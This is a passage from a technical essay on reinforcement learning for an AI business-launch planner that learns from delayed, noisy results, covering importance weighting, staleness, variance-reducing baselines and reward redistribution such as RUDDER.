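Small changes per token are enough to reach these values, because $w$ is a product of one ratio per token. In a plan of 2,000 tokens whose ratios vary independently, a standard deviation of 2.2 percent per token gives s² = 1, and 3.9 percent gives s² = 3. Much of that variation may be in wording that has no effect on the shop, but the problem remains if one counts only the 20 choices in the earlier example, and it grows with how much the planner learns from a round. An update that moves the planner from 50 to 60 percent on one side of every choice leaves the old launches with 46 percent of their value for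 the next update, and a move to 70 percent leaves them with 5 percent.

The weights depend only on the planner's probabilities, so the trainer can calculate all this without any results. While launches are still running, the trainer can check how far training has moved the planner from the version that wrote their plans, and stop training before those plans lose most of their usefulness.

### How much staleness language models tolerate

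Data is also often stale in language-model training, but there the reason is that generating answers is slow, so many systems let one group of processors generate them while another updates the model. Recent experiments consistently show that training tolerates slight staleness but can fail when the data is very stale.

*DORA* allows a lag of up to three versions and estimates that this lowers answer quality by at most 0.34 percent, because the model improves by only about 0.11 percent per update. This suggests that the old answers are nearly as good as new ones, but it doesn't directly measure how they affect the updates. The estimate also assumes slow improvement, but a planner that gets only two rounds a year needs to improve a lot in each. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), average accuracy fell for every algorithm tested when the number of updates per batch of answers rose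 from 4 to 16.

Accuracy can drop suddenly when the answer-writing model is refreshed less often. *Probe the Harness* (2026) trained a small model to solve school mathematics problems with a standard method. Three runs that refreshed the answer-writing model every 64 updates ended with 74 to 78 percent accuracy, while three that refreshed it every 96 updates ended with 10 to 28 percent.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied such collapses in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*. They trained two Llama models with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, and varied both the refresh interval and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Whether training collapsed depended roughly on the product of the two. When the interval doubled from 8 to 16 updates, the largest stable learning rate in their tests halved. If the pattern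 carries over to planners, it limits how much training on uncorrected data can safely change the planner each half-year. A company couldn't avoid the limit by making more updates between results, because each update would have to be smaller.

Song and colleagues also found that unstable runs could improve for a while before they collapsed. At one setting near the boundary, the collapse came after ten refreshes. With two refreshes a year, training would appear to succeed for five years before it collapsed. They tested most settings with only one run, and the exact limits depend on the model.

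*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) reports that stale answers contain useful information, and traces the failures to updates that push the model away from bad answers it is now unlikely to write. The standard safeguard of ignoring tokens whose probability has changed too much also discards much of the useful information.

Other methods adjust to the effective sample size. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the effective sample size fell before accuracy collapsed in a training run on data ten updates old. Their method shrinks each update in proportion to the square root of the effective share of the sample, relative to its usual value. If the share falls to 37 percent of its usual value, the update is 61 percent of its normal size. They report stable training on data up to 128 updates old.

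*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (Mohajer Hamidi, Behdin and colleagues, 2026) changes the weights instead. It raises each weight to a power α between 0 and 1, choosing the largest α that keeps the effective sample size above a target. With normal log-weights and s² = 3, a power of one half raises the effective share from 5 to 47 percent. This introduces bias, because the weighted data then represent a compromise between the old and new models. On data 32 updates old, the method reached an average accuracy of 44.4 percent on five sets of mathematics problems, compared with 42.3 for the best of four rival methods and 34.2 for plain GRPO. The experiment included no comparison on new data, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy was still lost to staleness.

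In all of these mathematics experiments, a correct answer stays correct however old it is. But when a launch plan is a year old, both the planner and the market have changed since it was made. Importance weights correct for the change in the planner but not for the change in the market.

### Training forecasters on events as they happen

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an AI agent on delayed real-world results, though for forecasts instead of plans. The system collects about 2,000 questions a day from 72 websites, such as whether the temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range, and filters them down to 500. At eight in the evening, the agent searches the web at least once for each question and estimates the event's probability. The system stores the agent's work, looks up the outcomes 24 and a half hours later and then updates the model. If the agent gave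 probability $p$, the reward is $-(p-z)^2$, where $z$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. A forecast of 70 percent earns −0.09 if the event happens and −0.49 if it doesn't.

Han and colleagues trained three open models of 3 to 8 billion weights for eight days and tested each day's saved version on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy generally rose over time, and the predicted probabilities came closer to how often the events happened. Han and colleagues show these gains in graphs without exact figures. The trained models also did better on a separate set of multiple-choice and numerical questions over five days, although that set has at most 50 questions a day.

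So delayed results from the real world can train a model, at least when the delay is a day. But some of the improvement may have come from learning to use a valid format rather than to predict events, since an invalid format earned the lowest possible reward. Agents could also look up the odds on betting sites, an advantage that Han and colleagues acknowledge but did not measure.

Even after one day, an average of 35.65 percent of the questions had no retrievable answer, and Han and colleagues discarded them. Some answers were missing because websites were slow, and others because events had been postponed or cancelled, which makes those cases similar to abandoned plans. Eight rounds took a little over a week, but they would take four years if each round had to wait six months for results.

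Another advantage of forecasting over planning is that one outcome can be used to score any number of forecasts, because the event turns out the same way whatever the model predicts. Han and colleagues sampled four forecasts per question. But a shop can carry out only one of four launch plans, so the results of the other three remain unknown.

For the same reason, a forecaster can train on past events without waiting. The trainer hides the outcome, gives the model only information from before the event and scores its forecast immediately. Han and colleagues describe two earlier projects of this kind, one with more than 110,000 events from the prediction market Polymarket and the other with about 10,000 questions. The main risk is that the model's earlier training data already included the outcome, which can't happen with events that are still in the future.

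A company's records don't allow such a shortcut for new plans, because they show only what shops earned under the plans that managers chose. Importance weights make it possible to use old results to evaluate plans that were rare in the past, provided the company knows how likely managers were to choose them. If the chance of choosing a plan was zero, calculating its weight would require dividing by zero, so the company has to launch the plan and wait for the result or rely on a prediction.

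## Subtracting what the plan did not cause

A trainer can use a company's old records to build a baseline from what each shop usually earns, although the records can't show what a new plan would earn. Subtracting this baseline can remove the noise that comes from differences between shops. To remove some of the luck as well, the trainer needs information that the brief doesn't contain.

### Why subtracting a forecast is safe

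A baseline can't change the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the plan. Write $g$ for $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the direction that makes plan $y$ more likely. For a given brief $x$, the baseline's average contribution to the update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_y[b(x)\,g]=b(x)\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\sum_y\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

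The second step works because the gradient of a logarithm is the gradient of the quantity divided by the quantity itself. The third works because the probabilities of all possible plans add up to 1, whatever the planner's weights are.

The proof holds for any forecast, however poor. If the trainer overestimates a shop's profit by 100, nearly every plan for that shop looks like a failure, and each update makes the planner less likely to choose the plan it tried. The planner's usual plans receive many small updates and its rare plans receive a few large ones, so the updates cancel out over enough launches, and the bad forecast adds noise but no bias. The trainer can therefore build the forecast from launches that followed managers' own plans.

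### The best number to subtract

For one brief, the variance of the update, added up over all the planner's weights and leaving out the step size, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b)^2\lVert g\rVert^2\big]-\big\lVert\mathbb{E}[r\,g]\big\rVert^2$$

Only the first term contains $b$. Setting its derivative to zero gives the baseline with the lowest variance:

$$b^*(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\lVert g\rVert^2\mid x\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\mid x\big]}$$

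The baseline that minimizes variance, $b^*$, is an average of the results in which plans with large gradients count for more. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also gives the extra variance from using any other baseline $b$ as $\mathbb{E}[\lVert g\rVert^2](b-b^*)^2$. A baseline that is off by 20 therefore adds four times as much variance as one off by 10.

Most trainers use the plain average as the baseline. Suppose the planner writes plan A 90 percent of the time and plan B 10 percent of the time, one adjustable weight controls the choice, and plan B earns 10 more. The gradient is nine times as large for plan B as for plan A, so the best baseline is 9 above plan A's average, while the plain average is only 1 above it. The error of 8 raises the variance of the update by 64/900, or about 7 percent. If the trainer also ignores the differences between shops, the squared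 error grows by 1,600 on average, adding another 178 percent. Forecasting each shop's profit well therefore reduces the variance far more than weighting the average correctly.

### What the forecast leaves behind

A baseline that knows only the brief is the same whether or not the street floods in the third month. It can remove $\omega^2$, but it leaves all of $\sigma^2$. To get further, the trainer has to measure some of the luck. The last row of this table assumes that records of outside shocks explain 60 percent of it:

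| Subtracted from the result | Noise variance left | Plan's share of a single result | Executions per plan to detect a gap of 10 | Executions to learn the 20 choices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overall average | 2,500 | 4% | 392 | 520 |
| Accurate forecast for the shop | 900 | 10% | 142 | 200 |
| Forecast and measured shocks | 360 | 22% | 57 | 92 |

At $50,000 per launch, comparing two plans costs $39.2 million with no adjustment, $14.2 million with the forecast and $5.7 million with both.

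Neither adjustment will be perfect. If the forecast misses a shop's usual profit by a standard deviation of 15, the noise variance is 1,125 instead of 900, and the company needs 177 executions per plan instead of 142. The 60 percent figure is also optimistic. In the earlier breakdown of luck, outside events contributed 400 of the 900 units of variance, variation in execution 400 and measurement error 100, so even a perfect record of outside events would explain only 44 percent of the variance. To reach 60 percent, the company would also have to explain about a third of the variation in execution, perhaps by using how well each manager had run earlier launches.

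### Recording what happened during the execution

Let $z$ be a record of outside events during the six months, such as local weather and roadworks. The planner doesn't have $z$ when it writes the plan, but the trainer has it by the time the result arrives and can subtract a baseline $b(x,z)$. The proof above still works if $z$ is independent of the plan for a given brief, because the average of $g$ is then zero for every value of $z$.

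*Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) proved this for tasks in which the results depend partly on an outside process, such as the arrival of work, that the agent can't affect. In the paper's simplest test, an agent sent incoming computing jobs to one of two servers. The best rule is to pick the shorter queue, but job sizes varied so much that a burst of large jobs could make a good decision look bad. A baseline that used the actual sequence of jobs reduced the variance of the policy gradient by a factor of 50 compared with one that used only the queue lengths, and the trained agent's reward in new tests was 33 percent higher.

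They got similar results in harder simulations. Their baselines improved rewards by 25 to 33 percent in a larger version of the server task and in video streaming over an unreliable network, and the trained policies beat the best hand-written rule in both. For simulated robots that had to walk in random wind, run over floating tiles or follow a moving target, the improvement ranged from 25 percent to a factor of three.

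However, these experiments relied on repeating the same sequence of jobs or gusts many times so that the trainer could learn what results to expect under that sequence. When Mao and colleagues instead had a neural network learn the baseline directly from the sequences, early tests showed no significant improvement over the ordinary baseline. They left for future work the case where inputs can't be repeated. A shop faces this case because it can't rerun a spring under the same conditions.

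A company with 200 results could still fit a simple regression of profit on a few measured events. If luck and the measurements are roughly normally distributed, estimating the effects of five events adds about 3 percent to the remaining variance. Estimating 100 effects doubles it, from 460 (of which the plan contributes 100) to about 925, only slightly less than the 1,000 left by the shop forecast alone. The events also have to differ between shops. A cohort shock reaches every launch in a round, so the company can't estimate its effect from one round.

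### Removing the reward that the planner can't affect

One can also try to split the reward itself instead of adding information to the baseline. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) considers rewards that are the sum of a part that depends only on outside conditions and a part that the agent can influence. It proves that the best policy for the second part alone is also the best policy for the whole reward.

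Dietterich and colleagues were motivated by a mobile phone network, in which an agent adjusts when phones switch to another frequency band and gets a lower reward when more users have slow connections. The reward depends heavily on how many people are using their phones. The researchers built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 cells, identified outside conditions automatically, used a regression to predict the reward from those conditions, and trained the agent on the part of the reward that the regression didn't predict. This agent reached its final performance after 165 steps. An agent trained on the full reward had achieved 73 percent of the same improvement by then and needed another 90 steps for the rest.

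Removing the outside part can also backfire. If $X$ is the outside part of the total reward and $E$ is the rest, removing $X$ lowers the variance only if

$$\operatorname{Var}(X)>-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,E)$$

Suppose bad weather lowers a shop's walk-in sales but raises its delivery sales. Walk-in sales have a variance of 100, the rest of the profit has a variance of 900, and their covariance is −100. The total variance is 100 + 900 − 200 = 800, so subtracting walk-in sales raises it to 900. In a test that Dietterich and colleagues designed to violate the condition, an agent that received only the true controllable part of the reward learned more slowly than one that received the full reward. Their automatic methods avoided the slowdown, apparently because they found additional outside variation that the designers hadn't noticed.

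A regression that chooses how much to subtract avoids this problem. Online companies use one in their experiments under the name CUPED, short for "controlled-experiment using pre-experiment data". If $z$ is a measurement from before the experiment, with average $\bar z$, the adjusted result is

$$r_{\text{adj}}=r-\theta(z-\bar z),\qquad \theta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r,z)}{\operatorname{Var}(z)}$$

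This leaves $1-c^2$ of the variance, where $c$ is the correlation between $r$ and $z$. In the weather example, the same formula gives θ = 0, so the trainer would subtract nothing. Microsoft researchers introduced CUPED in 2013 and reported that it cut variance by about half in experiments on the search engine Bing.

For shops that are already trading, a natural choice of $z$ is profit in the six months before the launch. If its correlation with the result is 0.7 among shops that follow the same plan, the adjustment reduces the 392 executions per plan to 200. A perfect measure of how easy each shop is to run would have a correlation of 0.8 and reduce them to 142. Earlier data can reduce the number below 142 only if they also predict things the example counts as luck, such as a manager's diligence. A shop that has never opened has no earlier profit, so its forecast has to come from similar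 shops.

### Letting the trainer discover what was luck

Nobody can list in advance every event that might affect a shop. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a neural network to find the relevant information in the full record of what happened. In the paper's example, Alice plays a soccer match badly, but her team wins because a teammate she has never met turns out to be excellent. A fair forecast before the match gives her team a 50 percent chance of winning, so with an ordinary baseline, Alice's mistakes get credit for the win. A baseline that includes the teammate's skill, which is known after the match, predicts a win, so Alice's play gets almost no credit.

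The network learns a summary of the record that should predict the result well without helping a second network predict the agent's action better than it could from the situation alone. If the summary and the action really are independent given the situation, the average update stays correct and the variance of the surplus $r-b$ can't increase.

In one test, the agent had to match a given number, and its reward was the negative squared error plus noise. It also received feedback that combined the given number, its choice and the noise. Ordinary training did much worse as the noise grew, while the new method's performance hardly changed. But with very little noise, the new method did worse than ordinary training because its learned summary still contained traces of the action, so the method counted part of the agent's own success as luck.

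A longer task required the agent to pick up a key, collect apples of random value and then open a door for a small reward. Standard training needed about 3 billion steps before the agent opened the door 80 percent of the time, and the new method reached that rate much sooner. When Mesnard and colleagues mixed several tasks within one episode, their method solved all of them in under 500 million steps, while standard training still failed on the tasks with small rewards after 2 billion.

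Related methods differ mainly in how they use later information. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (2019) estimates how relevant an action was to an observed outcome, and did worse than Mesnard and colleagues' method on the key task. Posterior value functions, from 2021, use later observations to infer what the agent couldn't see when it acted. According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the rationale for these functions is that a single action accounts for only a small part of the variance in returns. A launch plan also accounts for only a small part of the variance in its outcomes.

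The networks in these experiments trained for millions of steps to learn which information is safe to subtract. A company with a few hundred launches can't reliably train a network to do this, so someone has to choose the variables by hand.

### How an adjustment can erase the plan's credit

The plan must not affect the variable that the trainer adjusts for. Suppose a plan spends $4,000 on street advertising, which brings in extra visitors worth $14,000 in profit before that expense, so the plan is $10,000 better than the alternative. The trainer notices that shops with more visitors earn more and includes the number of visitors in the baseline. The extra visitors raise the baseline by $14,000, but profit rises by only $10,000. The trainer therefore scores the plan as $4,000 worse than the alternative, and the planner learns to stop advertising.

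Visitor numbers would make the rewards look much less noisy, so a trainer who judged a baseline only by how well it predicted profit would include them. In the extreme case, a baseline that included the final profit itself would predict every result perfectly, and the planner would learn nothing. In the number-matching test, Mesnard and colleagues found that performance fell sharply when they relaxed the requirement that the summary hide the action.

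Anything recorded before the planner wrote the plan is safe to subtract. For later events, someone has to argue that the plan couldn't have caused them. Regional retail sales are reasonable to subtract because one shop barely affects them. A competitor's sale is riskier, since the competitor may have been responding to the launch. A manager's diligence during the launch is also unsafe, because a clear plan is easier to follow, but the manager's record from earlier launches is fine.

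For variables that the plan does affect, Mesnard and colleagues correct the baseline by multiplying it by $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/P(y\mid x,z)$, the plan's original probability divided by its probability given the later events. This makes the average update correct again, but the ratio adds variance, and estimating its denominator takes a lot of data. The correction fails completely if $z$ reveals which plan the shop followed.

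### Reusing the same luck in a simulator

A simulator generates customers, weather and competitors from random numbers, so a trainer can run two plans with the same ones. If the two results then have correlation $c$, the difference between them has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(r_1-r_2)=2\sigma^2(1-c)$$

With σ = 30 and a correlation of 0.9, detecting a gap of 10 takes 15 runs of each plan instead of 142. Pan and colleagues removed much of the noise this way when they used shared random numbers to test fixed shop rules on the same ten markets. Mao and colleagues applied the same principle by repeating sequences of jobs.

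The saving in executions depends on both plans facing the same events. A simulator that draws every random number from a single list can break this condition. If one plan attracts an extra customer, each later draw in its run shifts by one place, and the two shops soon face different weather. Giving customers, weather and suppliers separate lists largely prevents this.

Sharing the market's random numbers across runs doesn't remove the variation that comes from the executor. In Business Arena, repeated runs of one AI model varied widely even though they shared a market. The trainer could also fix the executor's random choices, but different plans lead the executor into different situations, where the same random numbers no longer produce comparable decisions.

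### Group averages when each shop can try only one plan

GRPO compares several answers to the same question and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no separate forecasting model. This baseline isn't quite independent of each answer because the average includes that answer's own reward. For a plain average of $N$ rewards, this only shrinks the expected update to $(N-1)/N$ of its full size. RLOO avoids the shrinkage by comparing each answer's reward with the average reward of the others.

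This worked for Si and colleagues because they could start every proposal from the same code. A shop can't open four times at once with four different plans. If it tried them one after another, the test would take two years, and each later plan would start with the customers and stock left by the one before. Some plans can run side by side, as when an online shop shows different customers different pages, but a plan for hiring or choosing a location can't.

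The trainer could instead group similar shops and give each a different plan. How well this works depends on how similar the shops are. For groups of four, with each shop compared to the average of the other three:

| Baseline | Variance left in the reward |
|---|---:|
| Overall average, known from many launches | 2,600 |
| Other three shops, chosen at random | 3,467 |
| Other three shops, matched so that 75% of ω² disappears | 1,867 |
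| Accurate forecast for the shop | 1,000 |

Three randomly chosen shops are a worse baseline than the overall average because their differences and luck add noise. Even well-matched shops leave nearly twice as much variance as an accurate forecast does. Larger groups would average out more of the luck, but the company would have to find more shops that are nearly alike.

Group averages also have a weakness when an agent acts many times, because GRPO uses the same average as the baseline for every action in an episode, even though the chance of success changes along the way. Jiang and colleagues studied agents that answer questions with a search engine, whose chances rise after a successful search and fall after a failed one. The mismatch between these chances and the fixed baseline grew with the number of search rounds allowed. In extreme cases, such a baseline can be worse than none. A planner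 that writes its whole plan before the launch doesn't have this problem.

### Baselines that look at the plan itself

Since the plan also affects the result, one might want a baseline $b(x,y)$ that forecasts profit from the brief and the plan together. Subtracting it directly would erase the plan's credit, so the trainer has to add back the effect of the forecast:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(r-b(x,y))\,g\big]+\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(x,y)\big]$$

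Here $J$ is the planner's expected reward. The trainer can estimate the second term by having the planner write many plans and scoring them with the forecast, without executing any.

Several papers reported that such action-dependent baselines greatly improved the training of simulated robots. Tucker and colleagues found in 2018 that, on the usual tests, the learned baselines didn't reduce variance compared with ordinary ones. The gains came from differences between the published code and the methods described in the papers, and some of these differences biased the updates.

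An action-dependent baseline could help the shop planner only slightly. An accurate shop forecast leaves a variance of 1,000, and even a perfect action-dependent baseline would remove only the 100 that comes from the plan. A model that could forecast each plan's profit that well would be more useful for scoring plans before anyone executed them.

### A separate baseline for every token

Most recent work on baselines for language models deals with unequal gradients. The best baseline weights each result by $\lVert g\rVert^2$, which is expensive to calculate for a large model. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, approximate it with probabilities that the model computes anyway. For a token to which the model gave probability $p$, the approximate squared gradient is

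$$\hat w=1-2p+\sum_v \pi(v)^2$$

where the sum covers all tokens $v$ the model could have written at that point. If there are only two possible tokens, one that the model chose with 99 percent probability gets 0.0002, and one chosen with 50 percent probability gets 0.5. At each position in the text, the method adds up these values from the beginning and uses the totals to weight the group's rewards. Each token then has its own baseline.

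The models learned to solve mathematics problems, in one set of experiments with the help of Python code. Without code, the method's best score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination during training was 37.3 percent, compared with 31.4 for GRPO. On the 2025 examination it was 30.3, compared with 25.3 for GRPO and 30.1 for a version with one weighted baseline for the whole text. Training also stayed stable in runs where other methods collapsed. Groups of 4 answers did about as well as groups of 32, and using the smaller groups reduced the total number of tokens by 66 percent without code and 68 percent with it.

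The method relies on strong assumptions, for example that gradients at different positions in a text point in similar directions. It also estimates the baseline from the group's own rewards, which introduces a bias. Li and colleagues call this bias negligible because it shrinks in proportion to $1/N$. That argument is weaker for a group of four, although the scores didn't drop.

A mathematics answer receives the same score every time, so all the variation within a group comes from differences between the answers. A launch plan's result also depends on luck, which adds $\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\lVert g\rVert^2]$ to the variance of the update whatever weights the baseline uses. The company would still have to measure that luck or average it out over more launches, so the reduction from 32 answers to 4 doesn't mean that a planner would need one-eighth as many launches.

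## Moving credit from the final result to earlier steps

With any of these baselines, the planner's reward is still based on the final profit, so it includes any luck the trainer couldn't measure. *Reward redistribution* instead divides the final result among the steps that led to it, giving each step the amount by which it changed the expected result. If a plan raises a shop's expected profit by $10,000 and a street closure in month three lowers it by $15,000, the plan still gets credit for the full $10,000.

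*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method for moving credit to earlier steps when an agent takes many actions and receives one reward at the end. Several papers from 2026 still build on it.

### Paying each step for the change in the forecast

RUDDER starts from completed episodes and trains a model to predict the final return $R$ from the part of the episode that has happened so far. Let $\hat g_t$ be the prediction after step $t$, and $T$ the last step. In the compact form that *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) gives, training minimizes

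$$(\hat g_T-R)^2+\lambda\,\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T}(\hat g_t-R)^2$$

where λ sets how much the predictions along the way count. The number with the smallest expected squared error is the average, so a well-trained $\hat g_t$ is the average return of all episodes that began in the same way.

The trainer then pays the first step $\hat g_0$ and every later step the change in the prediction, $\hat g_t-\hat g_{t-1}$. The last prediction is rarely exactly right, so a final correction of $R-\hat g_T$ follows. The payments add up to

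$$\hat g_0+(\hat g_1-\hat g_0)+\dots+(\hat g_T-\hat g_{T-1})+(R-\hat g_T)=R$$

because every prediction appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The total equals the original return however bad the predictions are, so the best policy stays the same. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses the same cancellation to reward single turns of a conversation, and the last turn receives the result minus the credit already assigned.

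The redistributed rewards are more useful when the predictions are accurate. If $\hat g_t$ is the true expected return after step $t$, the rewards still to come add up to $R-\hat g_t$. Their expected value is zero, because a forecast that could be expected to rise should already be higher. The action at step $t$ therefore doesn't affect the expected value of later rewards. The trainer can ignore them and judge the action by its average immediate reward, without averaging over everything that might happen afterwards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this average differs from the action's full expected return by an amount that is the same for every action available in a given situation, so it ranks those actions correctly.

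"RUDDER: Return Decomposition for Delayed Rewards" illustrates moving credit to earlier steps with a business that repairs watches and sells them. The business pays for the repair now and the delivery later. If the owner adds the average delivery cost to each repair bill, the expected future cost is zero, and the average repair bill is enough to decide whether repairs pay off.

The predictor can also fail to credit the real cause. A model could predict a shop's profit from its month-six accounts without using the plan, and the plan would then receive no credit. To prevent this, Arjona-Medina and colleagues gave their model the changes between consecutive states instead of the full states. They used an LSTM, a neural network with a memory, because its prediction tends to stay the same until it stores something new. A network without memory makes a new prediction at every step, and its fluctuating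 errors would produce false credit.

### Three toy tasks and 52 Atari games

In 2018, Arjona-Medina and colleagues ran tests on small artificial tasks and video games. They measured how many episodes each method needed to reach 90 percent of the best possible expected return, with 100 trials for each length of delay.

RUDDER learned two tasks with delayed rewards faster than all the methods it was compared with, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. In the first task, an agent on a 31 × 31 grid could collect small rewards by running away from a bomb, or reach the bomb for a 50 percent chance of earning 1,000 at the end. In the second, only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The correct pair brought a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair earned 50.

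The remaining task resembles a planner's situation most closely. The agent chose one half of a tree and then moved through it at random. Each point on the way added a fixed amount to a reward that arrived only at the end. RUDDER again learned faster than a method that averaged complete returns, at every delay tested. But the agent could play as many episodes as it needed, and the record of each episode showed every point that contributed to the reward. A company gets few launches, and its records don't list everything that affected the profit.

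Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared RUDDER on 52 Atari games with PPO, a common policy-gradient method that trains its own predictor of future reward. RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and PPO on 20. At the end of training, RUDDER had the higher score on 29 and PPO on 23. If the methods were equally good, RUDDER would still win at least 29 games about a quarter of the time. The improvement was clearer on four games they selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER assigned reward to the actions that steered the ball. They warn that RUDDER's predictor takes extra time to train, has trouble with very long sequences and can produce false rewards.

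### A plan, two milestones and a result

Suppose the company forecasts a shop's profit four times, and all the forecasts are accurate. Amounts are in thousands of dollars:

| Stage | What happened | Expected profit | Payment |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Brief | | 100 | |
| Plan | The planner wrote a good plan | 110 | +10 |
| Opening, month one | The first delivery came late | 98 | −12 |
| Review, month three | The city closed the street | 83 | −15 |
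| Result, month six | Sales stayed weak | 70 | −13 |

(RUDDER's formula would pay the plan all 110. Subtracting the 100 that the brief alone predicted is an ordinary baseline, which doesn't affect the average update.)

With outcome reward and an accurate forecast for the shop, the planner receives 70 − 100 = −30, so the update makes a good plan less likely. Redistribution gives the plan +10 and assigns the other −40 to the late delivery, the street closure and the weak sales, so that −40 is left out of the planner's update.

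Over many launches, the 900 units of variance from luck might consist of 200 from before the opening, 300 from between the opening and the review, and 400 from after the review. All 900 are removed from the plan's reward, leaving only the 100 that come from differences between plans. That would raise the plan's share of its reward's variance from 10 to 100 percent.

Only some of the forecast errors cancel. If the model overestimates this shop by 20 both before and after it reads the plan, the difference between the two forecasts is still 10. But if it overestimates the effect of opening discounts by 8, every plan with a discount gets 8 too much credit. Averaging over many launches reduces the effect of luck, but this error stays until someone corrects the model.

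### What remains for a planner that acts once

The model predicts a result of $\hat v(x)$ from the brief $x$ alone, and $\hat q(x,y)$ from the brief and the plan $y$. The plan receives credit of $\hat q(x,y)-\hat v(x)$, and the credit for all later steps adds up to $r-\hat q(x,y)$, where $r$ is the final result.

If the trainer gives the planner all of these payments, its reward is

$$\big(\hat q(x,y)-\hat v(x)\big)+\big(r-\hat q(x,y)\big)=r-\hat v(x)$$

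This is the outcome reward with a baseline, so redistribution has changed nothing. If the trainer drops the later payments, the reward becomes

$$r_{\text{plan}}=\hat q(x,y)-\hat v(x)$$

which is the predicted result given the plan minus the prediction before it. The milestones and the actual profit have disappeared from the formula. The trainer could calculate this reward as soon as the planner finished writing, without launching anything.

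For a planner that acts once, then, redistributed reward is a form of advance evaluation. Unlike the grading scheme of Goel and colleagues, it uses a predictor that learns from measured results instead of a list of requirements. A launch's actual profit affects the planner only by helping to train that predictor. So redistribution works here only as well as the predictor, which the company has to train on the same scarce launches.

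This limits the gain in the earlier example with 20 yes-or-no choices. If the trainer fits a linear model, with one effect per choice, to the results of 200 launches in similar shops, the model estimates the direction of about 84 percent of the effects correctly, which is no better than a plain policy gradient.

The prediction is a much better score for a single plan than the plan's own result. Its correlation with the plan's true quality is about 0.71, compared with 0.32 for a single result. But the model repeats its mistakes across plans. If it wrongly rates discounts as harmful, it lowers the score of every plan that includes one, and scoring more plans does not average out the error. A planner trained on this model until it stopped improving would still get about three of the 20 choices wrong.

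As a compromise, the trainer could pass on a fraction of the later payments. Passing on one-tenth would reduce the standard deviation of the luck in the reward from 30 to 3, but it would correct only one-tenth of any error in the prediction.

A predictor still has practical advantages. It can learn from launches that followed managers' own plans, and it can be used to update the planner many times while the next launches are running. It may also generalize better than the linear model if it starts with some knowledge of retail. The accuracy of such predictors in practice has to be tested separately.

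Training on managers' plans also introduces a new kind of error. If managers offer discounts mainly in shops they know to be struggling, discounts will predict low profits even where they help. The planner's own plans avoid this problem if the planner writes them from the brief alone and the predictor sees the same brief, because the planner then can't base its choices on information the predictor lacks.

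### When one model plans and acts

Redistributing credit can help more when the model that writes the plan also carries it out. In the milestone example, an agent that also ran the shop might have chosen the supplier that delivered late. That choice would then receive the −12, and the plan would keep its +10. Outcome reward would give −30 to the plan, the supplier choice and every other decision the agent made in those six months. A planner that revised its plan at the month-three review would also have a later step that could receive credit.

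These later rewards are less reliable as measures of what an action caused. An outside event between two predictions adds noise to the reward for that interval, and the agent may act on something that the record doesn't show. Zhang proves that a record of text, actions and results can equally well fit a world where the action helps and one where it hurts. To find out which is the case, one has to restore the same situation and try both actions, unless one can rule out hidden causes by argument. Zhang therefore treats scores from predictors and AI judges as proxies until someone has checked them against such repeats.

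Credit is easiest to assign within text that a model writes for itself, because no outside event intervenes between passages. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. It splits the reasoning into segments and uses the same model as the predictor. After each segment, it calculates the probabilities the model assigns to the known correct answer and to a reference solution, and it credits the segment according to how much these probabilities rose. This requires no extra model or text.

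The method can underestimate reasoning that reaches a correct answer by a different route. Ielanskyi and colleagues consider this rare in mathematics, where most problems have one solution. A launch plan has no reference answer, and many plans might work.

### Learning from steps that led to success

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,547 papers on AI agents that carry out long tasks. It finds that a single final score becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and that researchers respond by constructing scores for individual steps. It also warns that the step scores used in training and evaluation may rest on the same assumptions about progress, in which case the evaluation wouldn't reveal errors in those assumptions.

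One way to score steps is to look back from successful runs. Hindsight Policy Optimization, a method from Jiang and colleagues, converts every action and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that two differently worded searches for the same fact are close together. It then compares the actions in all runs with those in successful runs, and gives an action more credit if it resembles the actions in successful runs, even when its own run failed. The trainer adds this credit to the usual outcome reward. Pooling similar actions introduces some bias but limits the variance of the credit, which is unbounded if every wording counts as a separate action.

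They trained models of 3 and 7 billion weights to answer questions with a search engine and to play TextCraft, a text-based crafting game. The version that compared actions with a fixed collection of earlier successes did as follows:

| Task | Model size | GRPO | PPO | Hindsight credit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Search questions, average score | 3 billion | 34.7 | 34.6 | 39.2 |
| Search questions, average score | 7 billion | 39.5 | 40.5 | 43.9 |
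| TextCraft, success rate (%) | 3 billion | 81 | 76 | 86 |
| TextCraft, success rate (%) | 7 billion | 87 | 89 | 93 |

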